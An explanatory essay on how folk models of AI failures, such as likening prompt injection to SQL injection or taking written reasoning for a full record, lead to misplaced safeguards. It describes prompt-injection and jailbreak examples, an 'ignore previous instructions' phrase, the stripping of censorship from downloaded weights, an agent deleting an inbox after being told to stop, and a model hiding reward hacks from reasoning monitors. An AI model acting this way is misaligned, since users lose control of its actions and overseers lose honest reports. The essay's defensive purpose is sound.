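# How mistaken beliefs about AI failures affect oversight and policy

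## What a folk model is and how a language-model system works

A folk model is an informal explanation of how something works, shared by a group of people who learned it from experience and conversation rather than technical study. "Feed a cold, starve a fever" belongs to a folk model of illness. People now have folk models of artificial intelligence too, such as the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers or that it learns from whoever is correcting it. These beliefs matter because people act on them. An office worker decides whether to check an answer, a manager decides what an AI system may do without approval, and a legislator decides what a safety rule should require. Each decision depends on an idea of how the system fails, and a mistaken idea can put the check or the rule in the wrong place.

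A mental model is a person's inner picture of how something works, used to predict what an action will do. Volkamer and Renaud, in *Mental Models*, a review for computer-security researchers, trace the phrase to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. They also cite Don Norman, who wrote in 1983 that such models keep changing and must be functional but need not be accurate. A mental model is a folk model when a group shares it and nobody in the group got it from a textbook or a controlled experiment. Security researchers later borrowed the idea, most visibly when Rick Wash described eight folk models of viruses and hackers among home computer users. A study of central heating shows most plainly what a folk model does for its holder.

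### Two theories of the thermostat

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they set their thermostats and found two theories in use. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep that temperature steady. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water. Most home furnaces in the United States ran at a single speed, so heating engineers regarded the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct and the valve theory as a mistake.

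The valve theory's most articulate holder was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. When he was cold he might turn it up high "to get out, a lot of air out fast", then turn it down again. From his 12 main informants and two other small surveys, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of this theory. (In one of the surveys, in Wales, 62% of the residents of 38 new houses thought a cold house would reach the desired warmth sooner with the thermostat turned up full.)

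He then asked how well each theory served the people who held it, and by that measure the engineers' ranking does not hold. The valve theory implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, so its holders have a reason to turn the heat down at night. That prediction is right, although the theory gives the wrong reason for it. The saving comes from a cooler house losing less heat through its walls. One woman said her husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that reheating the house and everything in it from 55°F to 65°F would use more fuel than leaving it at 65°F all along. He understood the mechanism correctly, but turning the heat down would have saved fuel.

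The valve theory is harder to judge when someone is warming up a cold house. Turning the dial to 85°F does not bring the air to 68°F any sooner. But a person who has just come in from outside will still feel cold when the air reaches 68°F, because clothes, walls and furniture warm more slowly than air, so overheating the house for a while helps. Kempton left open how large this effect is. The theory's clearest drawback was that it encourages constant adjustment, which takes effort, and it also wastes some fuel whenever the occupant forgets to turn the dial back down. Kempton still hesitated to recommend converting everyone to the feedback theory, because he thought that if people lost their reason for turning the heat down at night, the loss would be far larger than the savings.

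For practical purposes, a belief counts as wrong when it leads to a wrong prediction for the choice at hand. An incomplete belief is not necessarily wrong, since any model simple enough to use leaves things out. The same belief can be adequate for one choice and wrong for another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) applies a similar standard to AI, treating a claim as a misconception when it blurs a distinction that matters and so invites a mistaken inference about the system.

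"Folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's education. Lin makes this explicit and notes that the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. Some of the slogans behind the six misconceptions in the title began as careful arguments with a limited scope, and became folk theories when people reused them as general accounts of what language models are. Experts can also carry a model over from a neighbouring field. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many professionals with experience in web security misunderstand prompt injection, a newer attack on AI systems, because they assume it resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

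### From a description to a result

A belief can lead to wrong predictions without causing harm. Showing that it caused harm requires evidence of four steps: someone encountered a description of the system in a slogan, a product label or a law; the description produced or reinforced the belief; the belief changed a choice; and the choice changed a result.

Any of these links can fail, and the heating studies show failures at every step after the first. Bill thought somebody had explained thermostats to him once or twice, but he had forgotten what they told him. During the interview he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. A correct description can therefore leave a belief unchanged. Bill also didn't always act on his beliefs.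 He sometimes left the dial alone because turning it up for quick warmth seemed sinful to him.

The remaining failures come from a follow-up study. Kempton's *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss* found that everyone who gave a clear answer thought heat loss depended on the volume of the heated space, when it actually depends on the outer surface. The rooms people closed off to save heat all had outside walls, so the belief led nobody in the sample to a worse decision. It could mislead a family choosing between closing an ordinary bedroom and closing an extension with three outside walls. In another house, the family acted on a valve theory and changed the thermostat setting often and over a wide range, but there was no sign that this wasted energy. The house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the dial at one slightly higher setting all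 day.

The follow-up also fixed a weakness in the first study, which had interviews from Michigan and automatic thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey, but not both for any household. Kempton attributed one New Jersey family's almost hourly adjustments to the valve theory, but conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. For the follow-up, he interviewed the occupants of seven Michigan houses and installed instruments in the same houses.

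In one case, a nutritionist Kempton calls Jonelle first described a regular daily routine and a thermostat that works by feedback, but instruments recorded settings from 50°F to 86°F with no daily cycle. She compared a high setting to preheating an oven only in a second interview, with graphs of her own behaviour in front of her. If the study had stopped at the first interview, it would have attributed the wrong model to her. Kempton eventually found a match between model and behaviour, but wrote that two examples could not prove a causal link.

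Volkamer and Renaud cite a warning from William Rouse and Nancy Morris that researchers may learn what a person's mental model is without learning how the person uses it. Asking can also distort the answer. When one researcher asked people how bank machines work, they seemed to form their explanations as they spoke. An interview in which someone states a false belief about AI is therefore somewhat shaky evidence that they hold the belief, and it may not show how the belief affects what they do.

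When all the links hold, the harm usually takes one of two forms. A misplaced safeguard is a protection that would work if the belief behind it were true, but does little against the actual failure. For example, someone might delete a chat from the screen so that no record survives, even though the provider keeps its own logs. Misplaced trust is reliance on a system, or on a check of it, in a situation where it fails. For example, a supervisor might correct a chatbot once and stop checking it, believing it has "learned". Misplaced trust does not always start from a false belief. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international report on AI safety, describes automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI system's results without enough scrutiny even when something contradicts them. A tired reviewer can do this even if they understand how the system works.

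The opposite error is distrust without reason. Volkamer and Renaud note that incorrect models can also produce mistrust. The husband who saw no point in lowering the heat at night is a small example. With AI, a reader might reject every answer about this week's news because the model's training ended last year, even though the product had just fetched this week's articles. Unnecessary distrust also does harm, which a study that counts only excessive trust will miss.

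### How text moves through a deployed system

Judging whether a belief about AI leads to wrong predictions requires a basic account of how the system works. Suppose a company gives its recruiters an assistant that reads CVs, scores them and can send email. The assistant is built on a language model, a trained network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The deployed system is the product around the model, with its instructions, filters, stored data and tools. Most of the confusions described below come from attributing something to the model that belongs to the product, or the reverse.

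The developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Further training on sample instructions and human ratings then steers it towards helpful and acceptable answers. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and does not add a detachable layer. After training, ordinary use does not alter the weights.

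When a recruiter tells the assistant that it has undervalued a candidate, the correction therefore does not permanently change the model. It has an effect only while it remains in the text the model is given, or if the product saves it and adds it back later. For this reason, Lin separates three kinds of memory: what training left in the weights, what is in the current text, and what the product stores outside the model. The belief that the assistant learns from corrections predicts its behavior well within a conversation but may not in a later one.

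A model's context is all the text it receives at one time. This can include system instructions, tools, outside data and the message history (Anthropic, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*). In the recruiter's case, the context starts with the system prompt, in which the company's developers tell the model to score each CV against certain requirements. The recruiter's request comes next, followed by the text of the CV. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, assembles its context. The software builds a list of items and gives each one a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of weight. Whenever the user writes again, the software includes the earlier conversation along with the new message.

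OpenAI describes the roles as a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the model is instructed to follow the higher-level one when two conflict. But the model has only been taught to follow this priority, and it can fail to do so. According to David C, nothing in a current language model enforces a barrier between the instructions it receives and the material it is only meant to read.

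Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The recruiting assistant is based on David C's example, in which a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developers meant the CV as material to assess, but the model processes it in the same context as their instructions, so the hidden line may steer the output. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is a clear example of a misplaced safeguard, because an attacker can reword the command in endless ways.

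A jailbreak is a user's request worded so that a model does what its training or instructions forbid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives instructions for building weapons as an example of what a jailbreaker wants. A recruiter might instead ask the model to guess each candidate's religion and present the request as fiction. A survey of attacks, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), distinguishes injection from jailbreaking by aim. Injection takes over the system's task, while jailbreaking gets past its safety limits. The survey also counts a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions as injection, so the distinction is not always clear, and attackers can combine the two. It still matters when choosing a safeguard, because vetting the recruiters may reduce jailbreaks but does nothing about a sentence that a stranger has hidden in a CV.

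The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The product's software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This process can produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. For example, the assistant might report that a candidate graduated in 2014 when the CV gives no year. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives two causes for such errors. The first is that some facts can't be predicted from patterns in language. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern reveals a particular person's birthday, and the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The second is that most tests reward a correct answer and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

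OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would choose o4-mini, which gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

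Many products use separate filters that can block or replace text going into or coming out of the model. Each filter is built to detect particular kinds of content, so a filter for abusive language will let an invented graduation year through. When a model has open weights, anyone can download its files and run it on their own computer. The downloaded model keeps any restraint that training put into the weights, but it doesn't include the filters on the original provider's servers. Lin gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose official app combined trained restraint with filters.

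The last part is the tools, through which a deployed system can take actions such as sending email or deleting files. A system that does this is called an agent. In Bolin's account, the model outputs either a reply to the user or a request to run a tool. The surrounding software runs any requested tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the text that each one adds to the context can contain an injected instruction.

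An agent overreaches when it does something beyond what its user asked for, which can happen with no attacker involved. If the recruiter wants only scores and the assistant also emails rejections to the low scorers, that is overreach, even if every score is sound and nobody has tampered with a CV. Reading private data that the task does not require is also overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, likewise distinguishes actions that an outside attacker plants from actions that the agent starts on its own.

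Yan opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was text in the context, so it could influence what the model generated next but could not prevent a tool from running. A rule in the software between the model and its tools can block a tool call, either until someone approves it or entirely.

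Even then, the user has to know which tools the rule covers. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which must provide their own protections. A user might hear that the agent is sandboxed, which is true of its command-line tool, and wrongly assume that they can stop watching after connecting it to an outside email tool.

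## Technical comparison of common descriptions with how the systems fail

The user in that last example hears the word "sandboxed", which is true of part of the product, and applies it to a part it doesn't cover. Lin traces most misconceptions about language models to this sort of confusion. The taxonomy rests on four distinctions: between the training objective and the deployed system, between everything a model has learned and the one answer a user sees, between the three kinds of memory described above, and between doing a task well and having beliefs or aims of one's own. People who confuse these things end up with one of six misconceptions: that language models only predict the next token, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only repeat memorised text, that they remember everything about a user (or nothing), that safety training is a removable filter, or that they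 think like humans (or understand nothing at all). For each misconception, Lin asks what it gets right, which distinction it misses and what practical mistake follows.

A technical comparison can show that a description leads to wrong predictions, but not that anyone acted on them, so it can't establish on its own that the description caused harm. It does narrow the search for evidence of harm, because it identifies the safeguard that someone who believes the description would choose and the failure that safeguard would miss.

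### Prompt injection as a form of SQL injection

Programs use SQL to send commands to many databases. A login page might paste the name and password that a visitor types into a command that searches the database for a matching user. Synopsys' *What is SQL injection*, a glossary entry from a software company, gives a typical attack. Instead of a password, the attacker types `password' OR 'a'='a`. The first quotation mark ends the password early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The command now accepts any user if the name and password match or if "a" equals "a". The second condition is always true, so the attacker gets in.

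A parameterised query removes this vulnerability without requiring the programmer to recognise or foresee the attack. The Software Engineering Institute's coding rule *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection* shows a login command with question marks in place of the name and password. The program fixes the command first, then supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for one question mark. If the attacker types the same string as before, the database compares all of it, including the quotation marks, with the stored password and finds no match.

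When an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, a recruiting assistant's model receives it in the same context as the developers' instructions. The developers can put a heading above the CV or wrap it in tags that mark it as data, but the heading and tags are also text in that context, and the model can treat any part of the context as an instruction.

Prompt injection and SQL injection start the same way. An outsider supplies something that the developer meant as data, and the system acts on it as a command. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, accepts this similarity but calls the comparison dangerous because it implies that prompt injection has a similar fix. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection at its root, so security staff who class the two attacks together will expect an equivalent, and may buy a product that claims to "stop" prompt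 injection. David C expects no such fix. Researchers are training models to prioritise instructions, marking data more clearly and scanning incoming text for attacks, but in the NCSC's view these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. David C also points to the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few of them had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

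The NCSC's alternative is the confused deputy, an older category of security flaw in which an outsider tricks a program into doing something the outsider lacks the power to do. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve.

This leads to different advice. Blocking known phrases does little. Marking the data sections is worth doing because it makes attacks harder, as Microsoft found, but it doesn't rule them out. Most of the protection has to come from ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, a rule David C takes from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's CV should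 therefore be unable to send email or open other candidates' files, because the company wouldn't let the stranger do either. David C also recommends logging the system's tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal them. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through the same recruiting case. The naive design puts every CV into one context, so an applicant can hide a line in their CV that promotes them or instructs the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In one of the paper's safer designs, an isolated model reads each CV and may return only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. A later step ranks the results without receiving the CVs. An applicant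 can still get the model that reads their CV to falsely report twenty years of experience, but this doesn't change anyone else's score.

This design provides part of the protection of a parameterised query, because a field that accepts only a number can't carry a sentence, whatever the applicant wrote. But the protection comes from the software around the model and covers only the form of the answer, so an attacker may still choose the number. The SQL comparison is therefore misleading about the model, though fairly useful to a developer designing the system around it.

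The NCSC post supports its case with a stronger claim than it needs, that a model only ever predicts the likeliest "next token". This is the first misconception on Lin's list. Lin accepts it as a description of the mechanism but objects when people treat it as a complete account of what a system can do. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connects a model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored 0.44 at best, although all of them generate text in the same way.

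Predicting tokens doesn't rule out separating instructions from data. Ordinary models convert a word into the same set of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) presents a design that rotates the numbers for data, so the two differ from the model's first layer onward. The altered model still predicts the next token, and in tests it separates instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. This improvement is a matter of degree, not a strict boundary like the one a parameterised query enforces.

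People also fall for tricks like prompt injection, and next-token prediction doesn't explain why they do. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching employees. According to the essay, current models are far more gullible than people, but researchers don't know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how companies train them.

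The NCSC's argument is sound if it rests on a narrower premise, that current models take in trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel with no enforced boundary between them. That premise is enough to support the advice on privileges. It doesn't establish that prompt injection will never be cured, because that depends on designs that don't exist yet, and David C says only that it "may" never be. The post offers little evidence on whether the SQL comparison has led anyone to misplace a safeguard, beyond its author's conversations with other security professionals.

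### Instructions in a prompt as enforced rules

A company that understands the danger of hidden text may still respond by adding a sentence to its system prompt telling the model never to follow instructions found in a CV, in the belief that a model obeys its prompt the way a computer executes a program. That belief has some basis, since OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes the system prompt as product teams' main means of control.

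An analysis of 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders, found 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER, CRITICAL or MUST NOT. Tool use was the most common subject, with 639 lines, while only 56 lines concerned harmful content. Developers thus use much of their most forceful language for actions that software permissions could often control.

The most common defence against attack in this collection is an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Of the 62 companies, 35 used at least one of five defensive techniques, and most of those 35 used only this instruction. Patsakis and colleagues point out that the collection consists mostly of leaked prompts, which is a reason not to regard the instruction as an effective boundary. But a collection of leaks can't include the prompts that stayed secret, so it shows that the instruction can fail but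 can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Some prompts also contain opposing instructions. In the study, 286 files contained language calling for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions may apply to different situations, and the study didn't test how any model responded. Still, a developer has to run a model many times to find out how it handles two conflicting sentences, whereas a programmer can look up what a program does with two conflicting settings.

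Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a system prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values. This is a convincing account of what the documents contain. However, the comparison could also reinforce the mistaken belief, because ordinary software is built to follow its configuration file, whereas a model follows its prompt only as far as it has been trained to.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes a reason the training fails. Products wrap each piece of text in tags that identify its source, such as the user or the model's own reasoning. In training conversations, each tag always appears with its own style of text, such as questions under the user's tag and analysis under the reasoning tag. To separate the effects of tag and style, the experiments placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role tags and measured how models internally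 represent who is speaking. When tag and style conflicted, the representation mostly followed style. An attacker who imitates the style of a trusted role can therefore gain that role's authority. The position of the text or a plain statement about who wrote it can have a similar effect. The tag that developers rely on is only one of several cues, and the attacker controls the others.

Someone who thinks of the prompt as a set of enforced rules will respond to a failure by making the wording firmer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show the limits of that approach with a booking assistant restricted only by its system prompt. A customer asks for a table for six and, under "dietary preferences", asks for all the allergies that earlier customers have recorded. A stricter prompt may or may not stop the assistant from answering. If the software gives the assistant no more access than the customer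 has, the assistant can't retrieve other customers' records, however the request is worded.

Rules enforced in software also have limits. In one published example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, and the system commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager, before it opens the calendar. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can still change what the email says. Prompts are still a reasonable place for instructions about tone and format, where an occasional lapse does little harm. An instruction such as "confirm before acting" belongs in the software because it guards against deletions that nobody can undo.

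### Safety training as a removable filter on a neutral core

Safety training changes the model's own weights, and the resulting restraints hold up better than a sentence in a prompt. This may be why people imagine them as a separate part, a layer of politeness and refusals that somebody can remove to expose a neutral model underneath. This is the fifth misconception in Lin's taxonomy. It is partly right, because many products do have separate filters, which the provider can sometimes remove without retraining anything. But there is no neutral model underneath, since the original training text already carries the norms, omissions and biases of its sources.

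Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which is censored through both training and filters. The filters interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the political status of Taiwan. The downloaded model comes without these filters but still has the censorship that training put into its weights, contrary to the popular picture, which implies that it would answer freely.

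Restraint trained into a model's weights is harder to remove than a filter, but people do remove it. Several groups have changed the downloaded model's behaviour without training a new one. Some trained it further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others identified and removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. According to Lin, the altered models answer politically sensitive questions and largely keep their scores on standard benchmarks. For a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, believing that safety training is permanent would therefore be a more dangerous mistake than believing that it works like a filter. This example concerns political censorship in one model, and it doesn't settle how easily someone could remove a refusal to help with weapons.

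The belief that a model's restrictions come only from a filter leads regulators to require that the filter stay on, which does nothing about copies running on other people's computers. It also leads buyers to expect impartial answers once the filter is off. The model's weights and its external filters should be tested separately. Lin recommends comparing versions of a model before and after safety training while leaving the external filters unchanged. Lin also recommends treating each round of further training as a change that can affect what the model covers and refuses. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter, so an inspector needs access to the model without its filters. A developer that publishes its weights should also assess how the model could behave after others alter it.

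### The model as a database that looks facts up

Suppose the recruiting assistant reports a graduation year that appears nowhere in the CV. A natural explanation is that the model looked for the year, found a gap in its data and returned something wrong. This treats the model as a large database with some entries missing. That description is partly accurate, since what a model can state from memory comes from its training text, and models can reproduce famous passages word for word. Lin lists the "giant lookup table" as part of the third misconception and finds traces of it in publishers' AI policies.

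A database returns nothing when it has no entry for a query. OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that false statements are avoidable, because a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Someone who thinks of a language model as a database should therefore expect silence or an error message when the data run out, and will be badly prepared for a fluent, specific and false answer.

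The paper shows mathematically that such errors arise even if the training text contains no false statement. It does so by turning the writing of statements into the sorting of them. Take a mixture of valid statements and plausible errors, half of each, and ask for a yes-or-no judgement on every one. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The paper then proves that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

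error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. V/E is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and standard training pushes it towards zero. When both terms are small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has to state some false ones. It could avoid this by always answering "I don't know", but then its output would no longer match the text it is trained to imitate in the first stage.

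Missing data do contribute to this. When a fact follows no pattern, the model can state it correctly only if the training text contained it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many never appeared. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

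Other errors occur even when no data is missing. OpenAI researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the question. Models receive words as tokens, in this case roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

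Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine did so. OpenAI's paper proposes stating the penalty for an error in each question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and give one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so guessing raises the expected score only above that level. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human judges also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

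Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents OpenAI's explanation alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI replies in its paper that the errors are inevitable only in base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. Much of the disagreement seems to be about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, whereas OpenAI accepts "I don't know" as a valid answer. OpenAI's definition is more useful to a buyer because it allows for a product that makes fewer false statements by answering fewer questions. Research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* offers evidence that this can work, since larger models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were correct.

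Someone who pictures the model as a database is likely to suggest adding data or connecting it to a search engine. This does help. In a test that Lin cites, supplying retrieved documents raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. But OpenAI's analysis also applies to systems with search, and a user who thinks search has filled the gap has a reason to stop checking. The better safeguard is to tie each claim to its evidence. A recruiting assistant could display the line of the CV that gives the graduation year, and leave the field blank when there is no such line. The recruiter still has to check that line, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this kind of attribution lets users validate an answer but doubt that it is fully reliable by itself.

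### Written reasoning as a full record of what the model did

DeepSeek-R1 counted the letters correctly by writing them out. In a case like that, the written reasoning helps produce the result, and a supervisor can read it to see how the model reached the answer. But supervisors can easily mistake the text for a complete log. The model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answers, and training can change what the reasoning mentions without improving what the model does.

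*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts unintentionally also covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

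Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), is more exact about these figures. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words connected with hacking. Over the same run, features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who followed only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking while it grew. They would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three by the end.

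A second run supports the view that the penalty caused the change. It was comparable, except that the penalty no longer took the written reasoning as input, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Both results come from small-scale work outside any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence about Gemini 4 Argon itself. There is still a good case for reading the reasoning, since even at the end the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. The 11.2% at the start also shows that the record had gaps before the penalty took effect.

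Someone who takes a model's written reasoning for a full record will assign a person or a program to read it, and may also penalise whatever looks bad there. Reading the reasoning catches many problems, but penalising what it shows makes this check less reliable, because the model may then leave out shortcuts that it still takes. A supervisor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as the tool calls it made, the files it changed and the solution it submitted. The logs that David C recommends for defending against attackers would also help here.

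This need may grow. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequential steps. If so, some of its reasoning might never appear as text.

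### The five descriptions and their safeguards

| Description | What it gets right | Where it departs from the mechanism | Safeguard it suggests | Safeguard the mechanism calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection is a form of SQL injection | An outsider's data ends up acting as a command | Current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data | A filter or product that stops the attack | Fewer privileges while the model handles untrusted text; fixed output formats; logs of tool calls |
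| Instructions in a prompt are enforced rules | Training teaches models to give priority to the developer's instructions | The model can fail to follow them, and an attacker can imitate a trusted role | Stricter wording; an order to keep the prompt secret | Permissions and approval steps in the software; no secrets in the prompt |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Many products do have separate, removable filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold knowledge, and further training can change them again | Keeping the filter on, or switching it off to get neutral answers | Separate tests of model and filters; assessment of altered copies before publishing weights |
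| The model is a database that looks facts up | Rare facts fail more often, and models can repeat some text word for word | A database with a gap returns nothing, while a model may produce a plausible falsehood | More data or a search engine, then less checking | Evidence shown for each claim; tests that count wrong answers and give credit for abstaining |
| Written reasoning is a full record | The text can do part of the work and often mentions shortcuts | The model can take a shortcut silently, and penalties on the text can make this more common | Reading the reasoning and penalising what looks bad | Reading it without penalising it, and checking it against actions and results |

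## Interviews and surveys about viruses and hackers

Each safeguard suggested in that table is a guess about what a believer would do, and checking it means asking people what they believe and how they act on it. Security researchers were asking home computer users about both more than a decade before chatbots became common. Home users are a good test case because they decide for themselves whether to install antivirus software, open an attachment or click past a warning, usually without training.

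Some of this research started from analogies that experts already used. *Mining the Mind* (Thompson and McGill, 2017) lists five that the security researcher Jean Camp proposed for explaining computer risks. Camp's analogies compare security to locking doors, hygiene that stops an infection spreading, crime that picks on easy targets, defending a perimeter in war, and a market in which people weigh costs against benefits. These analogies imply different precautions. Someone who thinks of burglary locks the door and relaxes, but someone who thinks of infection also worries about what they might pass on.

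Asgharpour, Liu and Camp tested whether ready-made analogies of this kind match the way people think. They asked experts and non-experts to sort a series of named security risks under five existing models. *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two groups sorted the risks differently, so advice built on an expert's analogy may not suit non-experts. Non-experts left about 30% of the risks unsorted, and experts about 40%. People evidently had other ideas about these risks, but researchers can't learn what they were from a sorting task with fixed categories.

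### Eight folk models of viruses and hackers

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home computer users in three US cities in 2007 and 2008, letting them explain security threats in their own terms. He chose a varied group and excluded anyone trained in computer security. Like Kempton in his study of thermostats, he was looking for the theory behind everyday decisions. He asked people about security problems they had already had, then how they would respond to invented scenarios.

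Both techniques reduce the risk that people make up an explanation on the spot. A past incident ties the belief to something that happened, and a scenario makes people reason with the belief instead of reciting it. When Kauer and colleagues repeated the study in Germany, one scenario was a call from the police saying that someone had stolen the participant's identity. They asked participants what they would do, whether they thought this could happen and why anyone would have picked them. The answers are still only what people say they would do.

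Wash's interviewees used the word "virus" for almost any malicious software, and he found four models of viruses among them. People with the vaguest model believe only that viruses are bad. People with the "buggy software" model picture a badly written program that crashes the computer or slows it down. They think that nobody designed it to do harm and that it can't get in unless the owner downloads and runs it. In the "mischief" model, somebody wrote the virus to annoy people, who pick it up from shady websites or emails. In the "crime" model, criminals use viruses to steal personal and financial information, and a virus may get in even if the owner makes no mistake.

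The four models of hackers differ mainly in who the hacker is and whom he attacks. The "graffiti artist" is a technically gifted young person who breaks into computers to cause trouble and impress friends. The "burglar" is a criminal who looks for financial information on any machine that is easy to enter. Other people picture professional criminals who attack only "big fish", the rich and important. The "contractor" is a young expert who works for criminals and raids large databases, such as a company's customer records.

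The models lead people to accept some of the standard security advice and ignore the rest:

| Model | What people expect | How the standard advice looks to them |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Some unspecified harm | General caution seems wise, but they can't tell which measures matter |
| Viruses are buggy software | Crashes, after running a bad program | Care over downloads makes sense; antivirus software seems unnecessary |
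| Viruses cause mischief | Visible annoyances, mostly from shady sites | Avoiding those sites makes sense |
| Viruses support crime | Theft of information, perhaps with no warning | Antivirus software and regular scans seem essential |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | Visible damage by a show-off | Backups make sense |
| Hackers are burglars | Theft from any easy target | Measures that keep intruders out make sense |
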